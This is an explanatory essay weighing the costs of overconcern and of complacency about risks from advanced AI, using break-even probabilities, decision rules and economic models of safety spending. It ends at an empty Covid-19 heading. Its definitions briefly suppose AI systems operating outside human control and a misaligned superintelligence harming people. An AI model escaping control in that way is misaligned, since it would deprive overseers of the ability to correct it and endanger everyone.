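# The costs of concern and of complacency about risks from advanced AI

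## Two ways of being wrong about AI risk

People judging the risks of advanced artificial intelligence can err by taking precautions against a danger that does not exist or by neglecting one that does. Both mistakes do harm, usually to different people, and much of the public debate over AI is about which is worse. Weather forecasters and airport security analysts faced the same problem earlier and developed the basic arithmetic for it.

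The risks discussed here come mostly from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that write text and software, analyse images and carry out many other tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Malicious use means that a person uses a system to cause harm, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is called p(doom). These figures are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction within ten years, while another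 may mean any lasting loss of human control, at any date.

Concern means treating a risk from advanced AI as serious enough to spend money or time on it, or to forgo benefits because of it. Concern may be well judged or excessive, but complacency is a mistake by definition, because it means giving a risk less attention or precaution than the available evidence warrants. Both words describe conduct at the time of the decision, while the terms "false alarm" and "ignored warning" also depend on how the danger turns out. A false alarm is a warning that people acted on although the danger was absent or much smaller than stated. An ignored warning is a warning of a real danger that nobody acted on in time.

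Governments risk both errors at once, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to limit the damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues that waiting for proof is unworkable when the potential harms are severe. It proposes preparing for some risks now and deferring others until more is known about the capabilities behind them, which may show that the worry was unfounded.

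### What each mistake costs

| Cost | Example | Who bears it | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Of concern** | | | |
| Direct spending | A government pays for a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities | Taxpayers, donors, shareholders | Visible: it stands in a budget |
| Delayed benefits | A rule holds back a useful diagnostic tool for a year | Patients who would have used it | Diffuse: nobody knows their names |
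| Attention | A legislature debates extinction and leaves AI fraud alone | Victims of whatever drops off the agenda | Diffuse |
| Credibility | Researchers predict a disaster by a certain year, and the year passes quietly | Anyone who later has a sound warning to give | Delayed |
| Worry | A student loses sleep over AI and gives up a long degree | The worrier and the family | Plain to them, faint in statistics |
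| Concentrated power | Safety rules cost more than a small company can afford | Startups, open-source developers, customers | Diffuse and slow |
| A faster race | A government hears that AI could decide wars and starts a crash programme | Everyone exposed to hastier development | Hard to trace to the warning |
| **Of complacency** | | | |
| The harm itself | A criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers | The victims; in the extreme case everybody, and people not yet born | Vivid, but only afterwards |
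| Lost preparation time | A dangerous model appears before the state has staff who can test it | The public and whoever governs at the time | Invisible until the need comes |
| The option to turn back | A company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and cannot recall them | Everyone, for as long as copies exist | Seldom noticed at the time |

Much of the case against early regulation is that it would delay the benefits of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which itself argues for an international duty to regulate, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because such rules would hold up progress that brings extraordinary benefits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation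 RAND, lists other drawbacks of premature rules. Large companies can bear the expense of compliance more easily than startups. Barriers to open-source work leave power with a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Badly drawn limits can also cripple defensive uses of existing AI.

Precaution also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, time or attention. These costs have a longer record in counterterrorism than in AI. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimate that American domestic security in the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost an extra $690 billion in direct spending and $417 billion in opportunity costs. The second sum includes passengers' time in airport queues and deaths on the road. Slow airports lead some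 short-haul travellers to drive, which is far more dangerous than flying, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 500 or more additional deaths a year, which security budgets don't record.

Sarma and colleagues think that such differences in visibility distort judgement. When a country fails to prepare and disaster follows, the harm is vivid and people know whom to blame. The harms of too much precaution arrive late and are spread thinly, and nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Before a disaster, though, the bias can favour complacency. A finance ministry sees this year's bill for safety testing, but its accounts don't show the catastrophe that the testing might prevent or the year of preparation lost by waiting.

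The person who makes a decision rarely bears all the losses it causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this problem for two companies racing to deploy an advanced system. In the winner-takes-all version, deployment costs I and goes well with probability π, which brings the winner a prize V. If it goes badly, it ruins both companies, and each loses D. A company that counts only its own ruin deploys once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. A planner who counts the ruin of both waits until V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. For example, if I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.9, the company deploys for a prize of about 22, and the planner only for about 33. So even a company that fully accounts for the risk to itself deploys too early. The model leaves out everyone else. Harm to them would raise the planner's threshold, and their gains from the technology would lower it. Officials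 have the opposite problem, since a regulator who blocks a useful system does not suffer the losses of the people it would have helped.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a given precaution, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without it the expected loss is pL. With it the probability falls to p(1 − r), and the total bill is p(1 − r)L + C. The precaution pays when

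p(1 − r)L + C < pL, that is, when p > C/(rL).

The quantity C/(rL) is the break-even probability. Meteorologists have long used the simplest case, in which the precaution works perfectly (r = 1). *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting with AI, credits this "cost-loss" model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. A grower who can spend 1 on covering a crop to save 20 should do so whenever the probability of frost exceeds 5 percent. A neighbour with a cheaper crop should wait for a higher probability, even if both growers read the forecast correctly.

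Suppose C = 1, L = 1,000 and r = 0.5. The threshold is then 1/500, or 0.2 percent. If C rises to 100, the threshold rises to 100/500, or 20 percent. Someone who puts p at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 15 percent should both take the precaution when C is 1 and decline it when C is 100. Their disagreement about p matters only for a precaution whose threshold lies between 1 and 15 percent.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the formula to three defences against a repeat of the 2001 hijackings. A second barrier in front of the cockpit door, at $13.5 million a year for all American airliners, is worth its cost if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5 percent a year. For the programme that arms pilots, the threshold is 2 percent. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would be worth their cost only if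 there were more than two such attacks every year. The calculation produces these thresholds without a forecast of terrorism, so a reader who distrusts all such forecasts can still judge whether a 0.5 percent chance is believable.

The formula multiplies its terms, which matters because adding them can justify protecting a target that nobody would ever attack. Mueller and Stewart report that the US Department of Homeland Security often scored a target's vulnerability and importance on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two scores.

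If costs are counted per year, the probability must be too, so a p(doom) for the whole century has to be converted before it is used in the formula. The formula treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. Stewart and Mueller note that governments normally reason this way because they can absorb losses that would bankrupt a person. No government can absorb extinction, so this justification is weaker for the worst AI scenarios. Some writers go further and hold that the size of L is enough to justify caution, but the formula also requires C and r.

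The fraction r is often the least certain number. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it lowers this to about 40 percent, so r is about 0.47. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same regime lowers it to 10 percent and r rises to 0.6, because the paper assumes the regime cuts the hazard accumulated over the whole period by the same proportion in both cases. The paper uses these numbers as scenario inputs, not estimates, but they show that r can change with p. A sceptic about the danger may therefore have to accept that the precaution removes a larger share of it.

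A precaution may also raise some other risk. Suppose the precaution that costs 1 adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a different loss of 1,000, perhaps because it slows the careful developers and a careless one takes the lead. The expected loss from this side effect is 1, the same as the cost of the precaution, so the threshold doubles to (1 + 1)/500, or 0.4 percent. For the precaution that costs 100, the same side effect only raises the threshold from 20 to 20.2 percent. A very small side effect can therefore determine whether a low-cost precaution against a huge loss is worth taking, so anyone who recommends one needs to estimate the side effect too. The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, complains that worst-case thinking can be used to support any position and its opposite: a nuclear power plant might melt down, and a country that does not build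 one might run short of power and collapse.

### Wrong decisions and unlucky ones

If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, the cheap precaution from the earlier example, without its side effect, costs 1 and saves 5 on average. It averts a catastrophe in only one case in 200, because the danger never arrives in 99 cases out of 100 and the precaution fails in half of the rest. A critic who looks only at results will conclude that the money was wasted nearly every time, although buying the precaution was the right decision in every case.

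The expensive precaution is the opposite case. At 1 percent, refusing it saves 100 and gives up an expected benefit of 5. If the catastrophe then happens, people will remember the refusal as an ignored warning, but it was not complacent, because the evidence did not justify spending 100. Mueller and Stewart make the same point about the 2001 attacks: the fact that improbable disasters sometimes occur does not make all of them probable.

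A weather forecaster can check a long run of 10 percent forecasts by counting how often it rained. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have no such record, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the field. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Judging a decision about AI risk therefore means asking what the decision-maker knew or could have found out, and whether that evidence justified the precaution. This standard is open to abuse because anyone can blame bad luck afterwards. Writing down estimates of p, r and C before the event makes that excuse easier to check.

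### Why concern does not settle the policy

Two people may agree that AI is dangerous and still want opposite policies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecasts but weigh security against innovation differently. Even people with the same values have to judge each policy separately, since each has its own cost, effectiveness and side effects.

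*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) contrasts two kinds of rule. Requiring companies to register a system with the government, once its development passes a threshold of money or computing power, has little downside and lets officials see what companies are building. Prohibiting the deployment of certain models in certain ways needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can revise. A 1 percent risk might easily justify the registration requirement but fall far short of justifying the restriction on deployment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* separates two questions that such comparisons tend to combine, whether protection is worth having at all and which means of protection is least costly. According to that paper, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not insist on the first question when catastrophe threatens, but would still have regulators choose the least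 costly means.

The sharpest disagreement is over measures that make sense only if the gravest fears are right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic interventions against an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. Their opponents prefer nonproliferation, which means restricting who can get the most dangerous systems. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Institute, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It concedes that governments have been slow to fund resilience, and that if they keep neglecting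 it they may have to fall back on nonproliferation, at a higher cost and with less effect.

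## The argument for erring on the side of caution

Many people who urge precaution do not claim that an AI catastrophe is likely. They argue that one mistake would be so much worse than the other that a modest probability is enough. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe would be a vast loss, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Precautions are cheap by comparison.
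3. Without precautions, the probability of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
4. Governments and companies should therefore act now, without waiting for proof.

The conclusion applies the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) explains the reasoning in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The worse a possible failure, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each sets the burden of proof according to which error is worse. Price thinks AI resembles the emergency room, so people who dismiss the danger need a much stronger case than people who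 raise it.

His example of a failure is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before the launch that cold would damage the seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

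For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the human species. The comparison does not specify what counts as a flight, which could be one new model, a year of development or the whole transition to advanced AI. It also implies a limit on spending. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. American policy analysts value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so removing the risk would be worth up to $8 billion. Counting future generations would raise that sum, but taking very small risks seriously does not by itself justify unlimited spending to remove them.

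Like Price, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio places the burden of proof on those who conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that they need very strong evidence, because nobody knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than people behaves as its developers intend. He adds that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and that nobody can be certain such AI is further away than that.

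The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) goes much further, arguing that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct and that the main step to take now is an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Its author thinks that human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. At that probability, the case for drastic action hardly depends on the asymmetry.

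### Whether precaution is cheap

Funding a government laboratory to test models is a small sacrifice compared with the loss of humanity's future. A worldwide halt would be a much larger one, because it would delay every benefit that advanced AI could bring. Bengio accepts that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, but thinks this is better than gambling with everyone's lives. His argument depends on the delay being short and on researchers using it to make AI safer, and it weakens the longer the delay lasts and the less it improves safety.

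Enforcement is also expensive and restricts liberty. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. States could enforce that regime to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by only months. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to license new models, restrict open ones and control access to the rest.

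Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some precaution, but they want a stronger justification when a measure restricts people because of harms that have not occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

A ban that only careful countries observed could also put careless ones ahead. Bengio says that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could refrain from any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI. Competing states and companies are very far from perfect coordination. A demanding version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may proceed without proof of safety, gives no guidance here, because nobody can prove that a ban is safe either.

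Sarma and colleagues raise another difficulty in their RAND report. The asymmetry argument can justify almost any level of safety spending, because anyone can defend one more investment by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Deciding when to stop requires an estimate of how much risk the next dollar removes, which the argument does not provide.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

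The third premise needs a probability, or at least a lower limit on one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can provide either. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past events. Scientists estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining observations of thousands of small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and its governance. The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, and in a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the practised forecasters.

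Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's record on other questions does not help in judging their estimates of rare dangers either. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard measure. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

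Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts, but they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who calls for restrictions on AI must therefore justify the probability behind them. Price instead puts the burden of proof on the people who dismiss the danger. The two demands are compatible if Price's applies to studying the danger and Narayanan and Kapoor's to restricting AI, since a study needs less justification than a ban.

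An official who refuses to state a probability still faces the risk, and by permitting or banning a system has in effect decided whether the probability is below or above the break-even value. Confidently dismissing the risk is a similar mistake, because the reasoning behind the dismissal may be wrong. If an expert calculates a risk of one in a million but has a 1 percent chance of having reasoned badly, and would put the risk at 5 percent in that case, the overall risk is about 0.05 percent, 500 times the calculated figure. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can give the probability that the model itself is wrong, so any such correction is a guess, but leaving the correction out is also a guess, because it assumes the chance of error is zero.

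Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked that these policies also do good if the risk is high.

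*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. Numerical forecasts make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well, and they complement methods such as scenario planning. This is a good reason to forecast the next few years of AI development, but it does not answer the thought experiment about rare events, since skill at predicting progress may not extend to predicting extinction. Bengio takes a middle position, comparing surveys of experts to economists' long-term predictions, which deserve some trust but should not determine policy alone.

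Wide disagreement about the risk affects the decision. If someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 10 percent or 0.01 percent, the average is about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest, warns that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled AI was about 1.6 percent, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3 percent. The break-even formula still requires the average when a decision can't be postponed, but when it can, such wide disagreement makes it more valuable to find out who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which makes reducing uncertainty a policy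 goal in its own right. Their 2026 essay relies less on the weakness of the forecasts and more on the costs of restriction.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a very small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor think a similar idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety. The idea is that if the loss from extinction includes all the lives that might ever have followed, it is so large that preventing extinction should be the world's top priority even if the probability is tiny.

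Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that raises the same problem with finite numbers. An unarmed mugger asks for ten dollars and promises to save a thousand trillion lives by magic in return. The victim puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion, so the promise has an expected value of 1,000 lives. The mugger can offset any lower probability by promising to save more lives. Someone who decides only by multiplying probabilities by stakes will therefore pay anyone who promises to save enough lives.

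Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid this problem. One is to limit how much any outcome can count, but then additional lives make no difference beyond some point. Another is to ignore every probability below a fixed cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and using the same one for dangers of all sizes conflicts with Price's rule. A third is to hold that a promise becomes less credible at least as fast as it grows, which deals with the mugger but is harder to apply to a physical or technical danger.

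Bengio denies that concern about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent probability to extinction-level harm, and he argues that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. This addresses how probable the catastrophe is, but someone paying for a precaution also needs to know how much it lowers that probability. A programme that removes a tenth of a 5 percent risk lowers it by half a percentage point, which is far too much for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to hold. A single donor may lower the same risk by only one part in a billion, and the argument for donating then depends mostly on the enormous stakes, as it does in Pascal's mugging.

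Schneier's complaint about worst-case thinking is that a very low threshold for taking a danger seriously means taking competing dangers seriously too. If a one-in-10-million chance is enough, people must also consider the risk of a war over compliance with a ban, so advocates of caution still have to compare probabilities.

### Planners who are too anxious

Estimates that are too high can do damage even when nobody is arguing in bad faith. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hyperanxiety" in its analysis of a planner, regulator or insurer who dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. The error matters most for what the paper calls a red line event, whose expected loss is large enough to make a regulator prohibit or delay AI. Suppose a regulator blocks any system with an expected loss above 5 units a year. A disaster with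 a loss of 1,000 units and an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 1 unit to the expected loss. If the regulator mistakenly puts the probability at 1 in 100, the disaster adds 10 units, which is enough for a ban.

In their proposed method, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The organiser multiplies the two figures, publishes the result with the story and begins another round. American insurers already do something similar under a federal terrorism programme, which has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The exercise also guards against complacency, since analysts who count only past events leave out disasters that have not yet occurred.

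Separating the underwriters from the people who write the stories is meant to correct hyperanxiety. Underwriters who did not write a terrifying story can approach it sceptically, and may give it a frequency close to zero. But if they share the writers' fears, their inflated estimate enters the total and may trigger a ban that a less systematic observer would have avoided, especially in the early rounds. Carpenter and colleagues call this part of their analysis a first cut. The favourable result depends on their assumption that underwriters judge more accurately as the stories become more extreme, and there is no real event to check the estimates against. Their model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so even an accurate estimate of the loss would not show whether a ban was worthwhile.

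### Measures that pay in either case

Sarma and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry by comparing two arrival dates for AI that transforms the economy. If it arrives in the early 2030s and the country is unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives only in 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring systems earlier than necessary, but can still use them. They weigh this against the costs of premature regulation and the danger of limitless precautionary spending.

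They do not choose between the two positions. They recommend robust measures, meaning measures that are worth their cost whether the danger turns out large or small, near or distant. Their examples for governments are:

- technical experts on the public payroll
- the ability to evaluate AI systems
- a way of tracking what the systems can do
- forums for international coordination.

Even if powerful AI is far off, it makes sense for AI companies to invest in safety research and for funders to pay for better forecasting and measurement. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close.

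Some responses can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what a model has been shown to do, because a model that helps to design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for observed job losses before helping displaced workers, but they need years to set up the retraining schemes and benefit systems this requires. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers would work. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

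RAND discloses that language models drafted most of its report, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The chapter on strategy is a reasoned judgement and does not estimate what the robust measures would cost or how much risk they would remove. However, people with very different expectations about AI support similar steps. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that the two camps' near-term policy priorities overlap substantially, despite their fundamental disagreement about the long run. The 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor lists transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement. It also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, which helps against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

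Only people who think the danger may well be small would see measures short of a ban as a compromise. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's essay argues that these measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

### Where four decision rules part

Whether to carry on, study the problem, take modest measures or halt depends partly on the decision-maker's rule. In the invented example below, the danger is either slight or large. If it is large and everyone carries on, the damage is 1,000. Modest measures add a loss of 10 but limit that damage to 590. A long halt forgoes 500 in benefits but limits the damage to 50. A study adds a loss of 1 and reveals which case is true, but if the danger is large, the response comes late and the total loss is 700. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the smallest loss possible in the same case.

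| Choice | Loss if danger is slight | Loss if danger is large | Greatest regret | Expected loss, 0.2% chance of large danger | Expected loss, 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | 450 | 2.0 | 150.0 |
| Study first, then act | 1 | 700 | 150 | 2.4 | 105.9 |
| Modest measures | 10 | 600 | 50 | 11.2 | 98.5 |
| Long halt | 500 | 550 | 500 | 500.1 | 507.5 |

At a probability of 0.2 percent, the four rules recommend four different choices:

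- **Expected value** favours carrying on, which has the smallest average loss.
- **Worst-case avoidance** favours the halt, because 550 is the smallest of the worst losses.
- **Least regret** favours modest measures.
- **Waiting for information** favours the study.

If the probability rises to 15 percent, modest measures become the best option by expected value, as they already are by least regret. Worst-case avoidance ignores probability, so it would lead to the halt even if the chance of a large danger were one in a billion. The halt would nearly always lose 490 more than modest measures, in exchange for losing 50 less in the rare bad case.

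Whether least regret favors modest measures depends on the sizes of the losses. If all the damage figures are a thousand times larger and the costs of the measures stay the same, least regret also favors the halt, and so does expected value, even at 0.2 percent. People who think extinction overrides every other concern reason this way, but the result is sensitive to side effects. If the halt adds a 0.1 percent chance of some other loss of 1,000,000, its expected loss at 0.2 percent rises from 600 to 1,600. That is more than the 1,190 for modest measures, so expected value favors modest measures again.

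With the original figures, expected value also favours the study when the probability of a large danger is between about 0.3 and 8 percent. But if the result comes too late for any response, the study's losses become 1 and 1,001, which is worse than carrying on whether or not the danger is large. One premise of *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI governance from the Institute for Law & AI, is that society cannot wait until transformative AI exists to build the institutions needed to govern it, because they take years to build. A government that builds them during the study could respond sooner. With no delay at all, the loss from a large danger would fall from 700 to 551, plus the cost of preparing.

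## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

The losses in the last example were made up, but economists have tried to estimate realistic ones using the methods that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what share of its income the United States should spend on making an AI catastrophe less likely. His estimates range from nothing to more than a fifth.

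Jones starts from the $10 million or so at which American agencies value one expected death averted, a figure called the value of a statistical life. Analysts infer it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a newsletter essay on Jones's work, uses the example of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. If an airbag costs $500 and lowers the owner's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, a buyer who thinks it only just worth the money values a life at $5 million. (The essay also discloses that Jones, who wrote the paper at Stanford, has since gone to work for the AI company Anthropic.)

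At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which exceeds the country's annual output of about $85,000 per person. Because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arise. That gives 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for whether the spending reduces the risk. The calculation excludes the value of future generations.

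### Jones's model

Jones imagines one representative person with an income y for a period of about ten years. The person spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the life that remains, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. At the best x, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other:

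u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The size of the risk is δ, and v is the value of the remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Jones puts in values that he considers low and gets

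0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

His fuller calculation assumes that the baseline risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP would eliminate half of what is left. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the risk without spending is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. If the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5 percent.

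The jump from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes from the effectiveness term, η, which is 0.01 in the rough calculation and 0.275 in the baseline solution. The other two factors are smaller in the full calculation than in the rough one.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The average best share was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, and in 65 percent it was at least 1 percent. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety, which is approximately when

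ξ × T × W < 1.

In this condition ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending is one-fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models of this kind assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A reader who doubts that can enter a lower risk in Jones's model, and at 0.1 percent the best amount is also zero.

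### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

The baseline programme costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the programme removes two thirds of it, so the benefit is 0.4 of a year's GDP. The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion. The programme removes a third of the total risk, and the lives at stake are worth about 120 years' consumption each after discounting and ageing. It is therefore worth its cost only if the total risk exceeds 1.58/(0.333 × 120), or about 4 percent. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent.

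The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix two units. It measures spending as a share of the whole decade's income but the value of life in single years of consumption. Ten years of spending therefore reduce the risk, while only one year's worth counts as a cost. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. 15.8 percent is then the right answer for a risk of 10 percent, and the rough estimate falls to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is too high as well.

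The table shows the best annual spending, as a percentage of GDP, for different levels of effectiveness. Jones reports three of the figures in the second column, and the rest follow from his equation.

| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | Jones's equation, 1% risk | All ten years' costs counted, 5% risk | All ten years' costs counted, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 | 8.8 | 0 |
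| 50% | 15.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 13.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When spending is very effective, the optimal amount can be lower, because less money is needed to reduce the risk. But below a certain effectiveness, the optimal amount falls quickly to zero. In Jones's own version of the model, this happens when spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. With all the costs counted and a 5 percent risk, the threshold is about 28 percent.

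A result from computer security supports the lower figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 theorem that, under broad assumptions, the optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Jones's risk curve satisfies those assumptions. With a removable loss of 0.6 of a year's GDP, the ceiling is 0.22 of a year's GDP, or 2.2 percent of GDP annually for ten years, however effective the spending is.

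The correction matters less to people who fear a larger risk. Jones cites median estimates by AI researchers of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though these estimates are not for a single decade. Anyone who accepts such a figure for the next ten years can still defend spending several percent of GDP on safety, if the spending is effective.

### The comparison with Covid-19

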